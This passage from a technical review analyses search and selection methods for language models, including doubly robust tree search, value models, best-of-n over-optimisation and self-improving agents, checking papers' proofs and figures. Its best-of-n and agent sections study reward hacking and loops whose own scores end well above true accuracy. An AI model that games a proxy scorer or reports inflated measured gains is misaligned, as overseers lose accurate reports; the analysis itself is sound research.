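Liu and Beam's method mainly aims to correct a mismatch between policies. Rollouts often use random steps or a simple rule, while the search is meant to select good steps later on. The average over rollouts therefore estimates the value of the rollout policy rather than that of the intended search policy.

Their *doubly robust* estimator starts from a modelled value and corrects it with what happened in a rollout:

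V_DR(s) = V̂(s) + Σ γᵗ ρ₁:ₜ [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here V̂ and Q̂ are the estimated values of states and actions, r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. The weight ρ₁:ₜ is the product of the ratios from steps 1 to t, where each ratio is the chosen action's probability under the intended policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy.

Consider a one-step example of the doubly robust estimator. Rollouts choose steps X and Y equally often, but the intended policy chooses X 80% of the time. X succeeds 80% of the time and Y 30%, so the intended policy is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, while plain rollouts average only 0.55. Suppose the model estimates X at 0.7 and Y at 0.4, which gives V̂ = 0.64. A rollout through X gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so its correction averages 1.6 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.16. A rollout through Y gets a weight of 0.4, and its correction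 averages −0.04. Since rollouts choose X and Y equally often, the overall correction averages 0.06, which brings the average estimate to 0.70. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the modelled values are right.

The corrections can be very noisy, because the weights multiply. Ten steps with a weight of 1.6 each give a combined weight of 110. Liu and Beam therefore mix the doubly robust estimate with the plain rollout average:

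V_hybrid = β·V_MCTS + (1 − β)·V_DR

They set β to minimise the variance, using the variances and covariance observed so far. On GSM8K, the reported variances were 2.62 for plain MCTS, 14.52 for the doubly robust estimate alone and 2.38 for the mixture. A reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so these figures must be on a different scale. If the two estimates were uncorrelated, the best β would be about 0.85.

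Liu and Beam prove that the mixture is unbiased, but the proof assumes that plain rollouts follow the intended policy. On GSM8K, the plain rollouts sampled uniformly from six reasoning operations, such as setting up an equation or checking a result. With β = 0.85, the mixture in the one-step example would average 0.57, much closer to the wrong policy's 0.55 than to the intended policy's 0.70. The proof also requires β to be independent of the results it combines, but the algorithm calculates β from recent results.

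Their claim that lower variance always makes the best action more likely to be chosen is also too strong. Suppose the best action is worth 0.6, ten others are worth 0.5, and every estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3. The best action has the highest estimate more than 9% of the time. If the standard deviation of its estimate falls to 0.05 and the others stay the same, this probability drops to about 1%, because at least one of the ten noisier estimates is almost always higher. The claim holds for two actions with normal noise.

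The results on GSM8K are nevertheless good. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning, and each search used 30 simulations of at most three steps.

| Method | Problems solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust mixture | 90.2% | 87.3–92.5 |
| Mixture with importance weights only | 84.1% | 80.5–87.0 |
| Ordinary MCTS | 83.8% | 80.3–86.8 |
| Doubly robust estimate alone | 80.0% | 76.3–83.3 |
| MaxMCTS | 75.0% | 71.0–78.6 |

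The mixture solved 32 more problems than ordinary MCTS, which is more than chance would easily explain. The reason for the gain is less clear, since the mixture reduced the variance by only 9%. Liu and Beam also report a higher "simulation efficiency", but this is each method's accuracy divided by the 30 simulations, so it adds no evidence. The experiment rewarded simulations only for correct solutions, so it doesn't test how well the method works with a flawed scorer.

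### Value models in place of rollouts

A value model can lower the variance of a value estimate without importance weights. ReST-RL, for example, uses one to score the states one step ahead. The variance of a full rollout's return equals the variance between the next states' values plus the average variance of the returns from each next state. Stopping after one step removes the second term.

In the 2+2 problem, full rollouts from the empty page succeed 71% of the time and have a variance of 0.206. If the search instead samples an opening and uses its exact value, 0.95 or 0.55, the variance is 0.038, so one such sample estimates the success rate more precisely than the average of five full rollouts.

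ReST-RL's proof assumes that the value model's errors average out to zero and are independent of the state. Independence is doubtful in search, because returning to states with high estimates will lead to more states that the model overrates. The same error also appears in every sample, so averaging more samples doesn't reduce it. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and full rollouts end in an exact check, the value model is more accurate than full rollouts for up to 16 samples and less accurate from 17 onwards. Value models therefore help most when there are few samples, since rollouts are noisiest then.

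ReST-RL separates the benefit of tree search from the benefit of the value model better than most comparisons do. On 500 programming problems from the APPS benchmark, the trained Qwen3-8B policy passed an average of 56.5% of the unit tests per problem. Generating 260 programs and keeping the one the value model scored highest raised this to 61.9%. Tree search with the same value model reached 64.2% in about the same time, 41.5 seconds per problem. Choosing among finished programs therefore accounts for about 70% of the total gain. The comparison covers only one model and one benchmark.

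The shape of the tree also affected the results. With the untrained policy and 100 programs per problem, 20 rounds of five gave 41.5%, ten rounds of ten gave 35.5%, and five rounds of 20 gave 32.7%. More rounds let the search react to earlier estimates more often, but they also took longer because each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, train a value model without any rewards. In their method, *self-taught lookahead*, the current value model scores the states that each possible action leads to. The training target for the original state s is then

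y(s) = γ·max V(s′)

where the maximum is over the next states s′. This resembles Q-learning's update, but without a reward to anchor it. If four next states are equally good and their estimates have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the target is about 0.10 too high before discounting. Training on such targets and repeating the procedure could add to the excess each time, as Thrun and Schwartz found in Q-learning. An equal excess everywhere would leave the ranking of states unchanged. The risk is that states with more options, or noisier ones, get a larger boost.

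Mendes and Ritter tested the method on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. They collected nearly 1,500 training examples from 50 tasks and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the value model. The agent then took the action with the highest estimate on each page. On 500 new tasks, with three attempts allowed per task, its success rate rose from 26.4% to 36.6%. With GPT-4o as the value model, it reached 40.6%.

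The maximum itself seems to contribute little to this improvement. In an ablation, fine-tuning on the numerical targets alone raised success from 30% to 34%. Adding a description of the best action and the resulting page gave 32%, and adding the model's written reasons for rating that page gave 42%. More rounds of training did not help on WebShop. Mendes and Ritter attribute this to the difficulty of predicting more than one step ahead on a complex site, though accumulating overestimates could have a similar effect.

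### Training on the search tree

A search tree can also supply training data for the policy, but the tree's shape then biases the training. Policy-gradient methods average over independently sampled texts to make actions that led to better results more likely. If a search completes one opening in 16 ways and another in one, a plain average over the tree's tokens gives too much weight to the first opening's endings.

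*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) corrects the bias that branching adds to gradient estimates by dividing the weight at each branch. If three endings follow the same beginning, each gets a third of the beginning's weight. The paper compares gradients from Qwen3-1.7B with a reference from independently sampled texts. As 15 extra endings were added, the relative bias rose from 0.125 to 0.488 without the correction but stayed between 0.122 and 0.126 with it. The remaining bias was present before any branching.

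This correction is exact only if the search decides where to branch before it sees the results. A useful search does the opposite: it looks at how an attempt went and samples again where improvement seems likely. Lu and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting bias:

ε₀ + min{2pC, 2ρC + ε_backup}

Here ε₀ is the bias before branching, p is the share of trees that the search expands, and C is a limit on the size of the gradients. The parameter ρ limits how much weight moves away from the original texts, and ε_backup is the extra bias from a maximum backup. The bound is useful when the search expands few trees. If it expands all of them, the first option is 2C, which is just the largest possible distance between two gradients of size C.

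Maximum backups add bias, but they also credit the earlier steps that led to a good ending, even if the policy would rarely find that ending again. Lu and colleagues use maximum backups for text, where an action always has the same result, and mean backups for games with random outcomes, so that lucky outcomes don't get too much credit. But a learned value function is noisy even when outcomes are fixed. The paper's proof that more search always helps requires exact values, and with a learned value function, more search helped overall but not steadily on every test.

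Search found slightly more correct answers than independent sampling with the same number of rollouts. With eight rollouts and access to the true reward, search found a correct answer to 75.6% of 902 mathematics problems, compared with 73.0% for independent sampling. When only a learned value function guided the search, the majority answer was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% for independent sampling. Training on the search trees improved average accuracy over PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, by 0.7 to 2.3 points across four Qwen3 models. DAPO, which doesn't use tree search, did equally well on the strongest model.

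### Planning in a simulated environment

A search over text can easily return to an earlier state by deleting what follows it. But an agent operating a phone or a website may not be able to undo its actions. One solution is to search a model of the environment and act only once the search has found a plan.

*Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses MCTS to plan actions in Android apps. GPT-4o first explores the apps, and the system stores the screens and the actions that connect them as a graph. It combines frequent action sequences into single steps, which shortens the search. Given an instruction, MCTS with UCT and mean backups searches this graph for paths, and a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scores each new node in place of rollouts. A single call to a larger model then filters the best paths and fills in details, and a 2-billion-parameter agent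 carries out the plan.

The system completed 52.6% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark covering 20 apps. UI-TARS-7B, which decides one screen at a time, completed 33.0%, and AppAgentX, which uses GPT-4o and reusable action sequences, completed 62.5%. AppAgentX took 16 seconds per step, compared with 2.8 for the graph search. The systems differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gain comes from tree search rather than the stored graph.

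Qin and colleagues also prove how the number of simulations depends on the value model's error. If Δ is the smallest gap between the right action and its best rival along the correct path, and ε is the model's error, the number required grows roughly as

1/(Δ − 2ε)²

With a gap of 0.2, an error of 0.05 requires about four times as many simulations as an exact model, and an error of 0.09 requires about 100 times as many. At an error of 0.10 or more, the guarantee no longer holds for any number of simulations.

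The gap between action values may be tiny in long tasks, because the model estimates the chance of success if every later action is random. Suppose each screen offers five actions and only one ten-step path succeeds. The correct first action then has a value of about one in two million, and the other four have a value of zero. These exact values rank the correct action first, but a learned model is unlikely to be accurate enough to meet the theorem's condition.

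The theorem also assumes that the stored graph is correct. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that it can become outdated when an app changes. A plan that is perfect in the graph may then fail on the phone, and more simulation will not reveal the problem.

A language model can simulate the environment when no graph exists. In Liu and Beam's household-task experiment, GPT-4o-mini predicted where objects were and what each action would do, while GPT-4o proposed actions. On 23 tasks with several subtasks each, the doubly robust search succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 19.0% for ordinary MCTS. These figures are very uncertain with so few tasks, and 19.0% doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 23.

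Errors in a simulated environment build up over a plan. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step plan unfolds as predicted 60% of the time and a 15-step plan 46% of the time. The search also selects plans that appear to succeed, so it tends to select plans that the simulator wrongly predicts will work. Suppose it compares 20 plans that would all fail in reality, and the simulator independently gives each a 5% chance of being wrongly predicted to succeed. The chance that at least one looks successful is 64%. If the simulator makes the same mistake every time, repeating the simulation won't expose it, and the plan is an exploitative continuation.

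Trying the plans in the real environment would expose such mistakes, but irreversible actions limit how often an agent can do so. On WebShop, LATS, an earlier tree-search agent, gets a reward only by clicking "Buy Now", so every rewarded rollout makes a purchase. These purchases are harmless on a test site but would cost money in a real shop. Mendes and Ritter's agent instead uses its value model to judge pages before buying anything. It succeeded on 23 of 50 tasks (46%), compared with 19 (38%) for LATS, and visited half as many pages at a 37th of the cost.

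An agent may get only one real result from an irreversible action, and that result arrives too late to inform the decision. One success is also weak evidence for the next decision, since it is compatible at 95% confidence with a success rate as low as 5%. The agent can still gather real evidence about steps it can undo. When shopping online, for example, it can search for products and open their pages, and use simulation or a value model only for the purchase.

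## Best-of-N selection and pessimistic scoring

In *best-of-n* selection, a model samples n complete answers to a question independently, a scorer rates each one, and the search submits the answer with the highest score. This is a search of depth one. An agent often has to choose an action before it sees where the action leads, but here the scorer rates finished answers, so there is no rollout noise or horizon error. The scorer's own error remains, and choosing the highest score still introduces bias.

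### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured what happens as selection gets stronger. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label the training data for smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as *over-optimisation* and often called reward hacking.

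They measured the strength of selection by KL divergence, which is how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual output. For best-of-n, the conventional formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for n = 4 and only 8.0 for n = 8,192. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version to measure how the peak gold score depends on the proxy's training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and n went up to 8,192. They trained each proxy on M comparisons between pairs of answers, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak rose roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0%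 for log M and 80.3% for √M. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

Their theory treats the quality of answers as normally distributed and gives the limit

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The first part is close to the bound on the highest of several normal estimates, since K is roughly ln n. The second part means that stronger selection eventually stops helping unless the proxy gets more data. This explains why the gain levels off, but not why true quality falls. The proofs show that selection can nearly reach the limit with an ideally fitted proxy, whose scores are right on average even for the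 answers it selects.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues study the fall itself. They define the *hacking threshold* as the selection strength beyond which true reward decreases while proxy reward continues to increase. To find it, they replace each answer's proxy score with its rank u among all the answers the model might write, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Write r(u) for the true reward at rank u. The answer chosen by best-of-n has an average true reward of

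f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

and the threshold is where the derivative of f is zero:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative below, so raising n moves probability from lower ranks to higher ones. At the threshold value of n, the resulting gains and losses in true reward cancel. In the earlier example, where the top-scored 5% of outputs are fluent nonsense, this threshold is n = 3.9, which rounds to 4. Increasing n further would move probability towards the top 22% of outputs, almost a quarter of which are nonsense.

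Khalaf and colleagues call their main theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows all four of the patterns mentioned earlier, including steady improvement. The theorem has two conditions. Stronger selection must make every higher rank more probable relative to every lower one, and the rate at which a rank's log-probability changes with selection strength must increase with rank. Best-of-n meets both. The theorem then says that f has at most one turning point, and the slope of r at the two ends of the ranking determines the outcome:

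| True reward at the bottom of the ranking | True reward at the top | Outcome as selection strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Steady improvement |
| Rising | Falling | Rise, then fall (reward hacking) |
| Falling | Rising | Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") |
| Falling | Falling | Immediate decline |

The theorem needs one more condition. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but f can turn more than once if r does. Suppose that answers in the bottom half of the ranking are wrong, those from the 50th to the 90th percentile are right, those from the 90th to the 99th are wrong, and the top 1% are right. The chosen answer is then right with these probabilities:

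| n | 1 | 3 | 25 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41% | 63% | 29% | 63% | 87% |

Accuracy rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if r has at most one turning point. The rule for the bottom of the ranking is also unreliable for best-of-n, because even a single sample can come from any rank. For example, if quality rises over the bottom 10% of answers and falls over the rest, the table implies an initial rise, but the best of two is already worse than a single sample.

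### Best-of-Poisson and softer selection

Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples one more answer than that number, and keeps the highest-scored answer. The method is designed to approximate the usual exponentially weighted target, which achieves a given average proxy score with the smallest possible KL divergence but is impractical to sample from exactly. When the scores are ranks, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum.

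Best-of-n is already close to that minimum. For n = 4, its divergence is 0.636, and the smallest possible for the same average rank is 0.617. Staying close to this distribution doesn't protect against a bad proxy, because the distribution gives more weight to whatever the proxy overrates. In the fluent-nonsense example, Best-of-Poisson reaches an average quality of 0.60 at its best setting, slightly below the 0.62 from best-of-four. Its advantage is that μ can take any value, so the strength of selection can be adjusted smoothly.

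Another option is *soft best-of-n*, which samples n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 it picks uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. It can therefore draw many samples without always taking the highest-scoring one.

The tuning method, HedgeTune, finds the best n, μ or λ by solving for the point where true reward stops rising. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, but it doesn't need access to the language model. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores once, from a more powerful reward model or a language model acting as judge. The tuning will miss any error that whichever model gives the true scores shares with the proxy.

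When selection is strong, calibration also requires many true scores from the top of the ranking. With n = 100, half of the chosen answers come from the top 0.7%, and a calibration set of 1,000 answers contains only about seven answers in that range. The derivative is also zero where true reward is lowest, so solving the equation can return the worst setting instead of the best. With the same data, a developer could instead calculate the average true reward for every n and see the whole curve.

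Khalaf and colleagues ran a controlled test with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scored summaries, where they reversed the order. True reward was the chance that a chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n improved on ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50.

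The more realistic test used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, with an established reward model as the true reward. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. The rise and fall in true reward was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less training data. With some proxies, true reward fell from the start, so the best setting was to ignore the proxy. With others, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n. Tuned soft best-of-n matched the peak of ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly level, so tuning mostly prevented losses and did not find better answers than a well-chosen n would.

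### A limit on how far selection can go

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what the best possible selection rule would be, given a scorer's average error. They measure this error, ε, as the root mean square difference between proxy and true reward over the model's own answers. They also use a coverage coefficient C, which is large when the model rarely writes good answers. For example, if the model is right 10% of the time and the goal is to match a policy that returns only its correct answers, C is 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-n from that goal is at most about

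C·ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as n grows because the sample becomes more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the model, including one that the scorer badly overrates. Suppose a scorer is exact except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score, so ε is about 0.01. Best-of-100 picks such an answer 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 picks one 63% of the time.

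Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much selection can multiply any answer's probability. It gives each answer the weight

max{0, (score − λ)/β}

and chooses λ so that the weights average one. For instance, four sampled answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 get these probabilities:

| β | λ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 40% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
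| 0.1 | 0.65 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The full algorithm uses one batch of answers to find λ and then draws from a fresh batch, accepting each answer with probability proportional to its weight. No weight can be much more than 1/β, no matter how many answers the model samples. More samples bring the output closer to the intended distribution without making the selection more aggressive. In best-of-n, by contrast, increasing n increases both computation and the strength of selection.

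With the best β, the shortfall is about ε√C, which no algorithm can improve on by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With ε = 0.01 and C = 10, this is about 0.03, while the guarantee for best-of-n at its best n is about 0.17. Both figures leave out unknown constants, so they give only a rough idea of the difference. The best β here is about 0.003, which limits the worthless answers in the earlier example to about 3% of outputs at any n.

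The guarantee has two practical limits. Choosing the best β requires knowing ε and C, which developers usually don't know. Performance can also fall as n grows, though not below the guaranteed level. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n improved and then got worse, while their method's accuracy did not decline. Their theory gives best-of-n nearly the same guarantee when the model already covers good answers evenly enough and n is well chosen.

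### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Huang and colleagues' method protects against the worst possible scorer with a given average error, so it treats every rare answer as a potential mistake. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead try to identify which answers the scorer is likely to misjudge. Their method penalises answers that a trained network predicts badly. This reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states that such a network predicts badly.

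The method takes the internal features T that the reward model computes in its first ten layers and trains a second network, P, to predict them. The training data are the language model's own answers to ordinary questions and need no labels. P learns to predict the features of familiar answers and should do worse on unfamiliar ones. The adjusted score of an answer y to a question x is

adjusted score = score(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

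and the search submits the answer with the highest adjusted score.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a small reward model called OASST, with n ranging from 1 to 512. The predictor trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly at each method's best n and at n = 512. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

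| Test | Setting | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best n | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| | n = 512 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | Best n | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| | n = 512 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Best n | 17.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| | n = 512 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak, which contradicts Yu and colleagues' statement that it rose steadily with n. Their headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at n = 512. With both methods at n = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

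On the other two tests, the penalty worked best with no reward model. The penalty doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so this result is mainly evidence that the reward model performed badly on those questions. It also means the right penalty strength varies between tasks, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

The ablations on GSM8K varied the balance between the two scores, from 0 for the reward model alone to 1 for the penalty alone. They also tried a standard version of the technique in which P predicts the output of a randomly initialised network. These are the accuracies at n = 512:

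| Weight on the penalty | Reward model's features | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The choice of features matters. The paper gives the weight in its main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the main results. The full-sized predictors had about half the error of the simpler ones but did worse at n = 512, reaching 78.4% and 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very good predictor also predicts the features of unusual answers, which would make its errors less useful for detecting such answers.

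Some of the gain comes from formatting. The instructions required a final line in a particular form, and the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that left it out. In one case, it ranked a wrong answer without this line first out of 1,000, and the caution penalty moved that answer to 996th. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many generated answers had the right number but not the required format, and that the penalty filters these out. Regrading the answers with a program that accepts any format would show how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning.

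They also prove that caution helps in a simplified model where answers are points in space and true reward depends only on familiar directions. The scorer measures those directions exactly but makes errors in the others. If its errors vary as much as true reward does, ordinary best-of-n gets 71% of the possible gain at any n, while best-of-n with caution approaches the full gain as n grows. However, true reward under ordinary best-of-n never falls in this model, so the proof doesn't explain the decline that caution is meant to prevent.

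### What pessimism costs

The proof assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better, but on hard problems they sometimes do. Suppose the usual approach to a problem is wrong, and 2% of the model's answers use an unusual approach that works. If the scorer rates the unusual approach at 0.8 and the usual one at 0.7, best-of-n will pick a right answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens 87% of the time with 100 answers. A penalty of 0.2 for unfamiliarity reverses the ranking, and drawing more answers won't change it back. Pessimism therefore does the most harm on the problems where a large sample is most useful.

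The penalty can also miss common mistakes. The predictor is trained on the model's own answers without any check that they are correct, so the penalty tends to be small for errors the model makes often. The earlier proof step that divides by zero would probably receive a small penalty as well as a high score. The penalty also doesn't help when the reward model's features are nearly the same for a sound step and a faulty one, because both steps then receive nearly the same score and penalty.

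Huang and colleagues' algorithm doesn't depend on familiarity in this way, but it caps the probability of excellent answers as well as wrong ones. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a cap of 316 times the model's own probability limits the algorithm to returning the solution about 3% of the time, even if the scorer always identifies it.

### Averaging the same scorer

Averaging several calls to the scorer reduces only random noise, because the systematic error is the same in every call. Many reward models always return the same score for the same text, so averaging doesn't change their scores.

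Removing the noise can even make the choice worse. Suppose a language model acting as judge gives a sound answer 0.7 on average and a fluent but wrong one 0.8, and each score has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows how often the search picks the wrong answer:

| Calls per answer | Wrong answer chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 16 | 83% |
| 100 | 99% |

With one call to the judge, noise sometimes ranks the sound answer first, but with 100 calls the search almost always picks the unsound answer because the judge is biased toward it.

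Averaging different scorers can help, but only with the errors that they don't share. If k scorers have errors with the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is the original variance multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With a correlation of 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half. Reward models trained on similar data are likely to give higher scores to many of the same features, such as length. Yu and colleagues cite experiments by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

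## Agents that keep their best-measured change

A lucky score in best-of-n affects only one answer, but a self-improving agent can carry the same mistake into everything it does afterwards. Such an agent proposes several changes to a program, a prompt or a model and scores each one on a limited set of test items. It keeps the top-scoring change if it beats the current version, then repeats the process from the result. The proposed changes correspond to continuations in lookahead search, and the test items correspond to rollouts.

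Hu and Tang developed their equal-noise model for this loop, and they also followed complete runs of it over many rounds.

### Real gain and regression to the mean

The measured gain of a change is its true gain plus measurement error. Part of that error is common to every candidate in a round, because the agent compares them all with the same current version. This shared part can't affect which candidate comes first, so suppose for now that the agent knows the current version's accuracy exactly. The winner's lead then splits in the same way as for any equally noisy estimates. If s is the standard deviation of the true gains within a round and e that of each candidate's own error, the real share of the lead over the round's average is

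h = s²/(s² + e²)

With four candidates, the lead averages 1.03 × √(s² + e²). If the agent tested the winner again on new items, the part of the lead that isn't real would disappear on average, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

Suppose the agent's proposals lower accuracy by 7 points on average, with a spread of 7 points, and that testing on 16 items adds another 7 points of noise. (When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote its instructions for sorting questions, Hu and Tang measured an average effect of −7.2 points after the first round and a spread of 7.1.) The average winner then looks like this:

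| Test items | Noise | Real share h | Measured lead | Real lead | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.0 | 50% | 10.2 | 5.1 | +3.2 | −1.9 |
| 64 | 3.5 | 80% | 8.1 | 6.4 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| 256 | 1.75 | 94% | 7.4 | 7.0 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

With 16 items, the average winner appears better than the current version but is actually worse. It is still 5 points better than a randomly chosen proposal, so ranking the proposals helped. The agent's mistake was to trust the winner's measured gain over the current version, which it should have kept.

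The acceptance step adds its own bias, even when the agent proposes only one change. Suppose the change lowers accuracy by exactly e, the standard deviation of the noise. The agent accepts it only when the measurement error favors it by more than e, which happens 16% of the time, and the error then averages 1.53e. If e is 7 points, an accepted change appears to gain 3.7 points on average but actually loses 7. If every proposal were like this and the agent drew new test items each round, 20 rounds would produce about three apparent improvements and a total loss of about 22 points.

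### Shrinkage

The fraction h also corrects individual scores. For normally distributed gains and errors, the best estimate of a change's true gain is

average gain + h × (measured gain − average gain)

The multiplier is the slope when true gain is regressed on measured gain, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the measured gain. The covariance is s² because the error is independent of the true gain, and the variance is s² + e². Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*.

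Suppose an agent tests four proposals on 16 items and measures gains of +5, −4, −11 and −18. The average is −7 and h is one half, so each corrected gain is halfway between the measured gain and the average, giving −1, −5.5, −9 and −12.5. With equal noise the order stays the same, but the top proposal's corrected gain is negative, so an agent using the corrected figure would reject it.

If the agent also tests another proposal from the same source on 256 items and measures a gain of +1, the multiplier is 0.94 and the corrected gain is −7 + 0.94 × 8, or about +0.5. This is higher than the corrected gain of the candidate that measured +5 on 16 items, so when candidates are measured with different amounts of noise, shrinkage can change which one the agent keeps as well as the gain it reports.

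An agent can estimate h from its own records. It calculates the noise from the rate at which two candidates get different items right, then subtracts that noise from the spread of scores to get the real spread. When Hu and Tang did this with 16 items, the error in the winners' average measured advantage fell from 5.0 points to at most 0.6. But estimates of h from a single run were imprecise, with a standard deviation between 0.12 and 0.21.

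### What the loops gained

The main experiment was pre-registered and used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The three tasks were TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types; Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types; and GSM8K. In each of 20 rounds, the model saw its current instruction and four failures, then wrote four rewrites. Under *greedy acceptance*, the loop kept the top-scored rewrite whenever it beat the current instruction. It reused the same test items throughout, as most such systems do. The table shows averages over eight runs, with true accuracy measured on 600 separate items.

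| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Final score minus true accuracy, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Final score minus true accuracy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 test items, the loop's own score ended 13 to 20 points above true accuracy. On Banking77, the score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy didn't improve. Yet no setting ended clearly worse than it began. The small test set reduced the agent's progress on TREC, where there was a lot to gain, and made its records unreliable everywhere.

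A small validation set can make up for its noise by allowing more search. GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, keeps a pool of programs and returns the one with the best validation score. Hu and Tang started it from a program that it had already optimised. With 16 validation items, its scores implied gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 items, the implied gains were 3.0 and 3.7, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The smaller set didn't produce a worse program, probably because the same budget covered about ten times as many candidates. MIPROv2, another optimiser, considers the same proposed instructions whatever the size of the validation set, so it can't offset the noise with more candidates. Going from 16 items to 256 raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 points to 11.4.

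*Scale and Selection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robot agents that evolve their *harness*, the code and instructions around the model. With 10 test cases, measured success rose from 30% to 70%, but success on new tasks was only 54%, compared with 51% for the original harness. With 100 cases, measured success rose from 41% to 60%, and success on new tasks reached 67%. Keeping every proposal regardless of its score made the agent worse within ten rounds, so selecting by a noisy score was still better than not selecting.

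### Lock-in

Reusing the test items changes the later rounds in a way that the simple model leaves out. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 62.5% gets 12 of 16 items right, two more than it should on average. The loop keeps it, and every later candidate must now beat 12. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% gets more than 12 right only 25% of the time. Against a typical score of 10, it would win 66% of the time. (This treats the two instructions' luck as independent. Rewrites of the same text usually share some of it, which makes the hurdle lower.)

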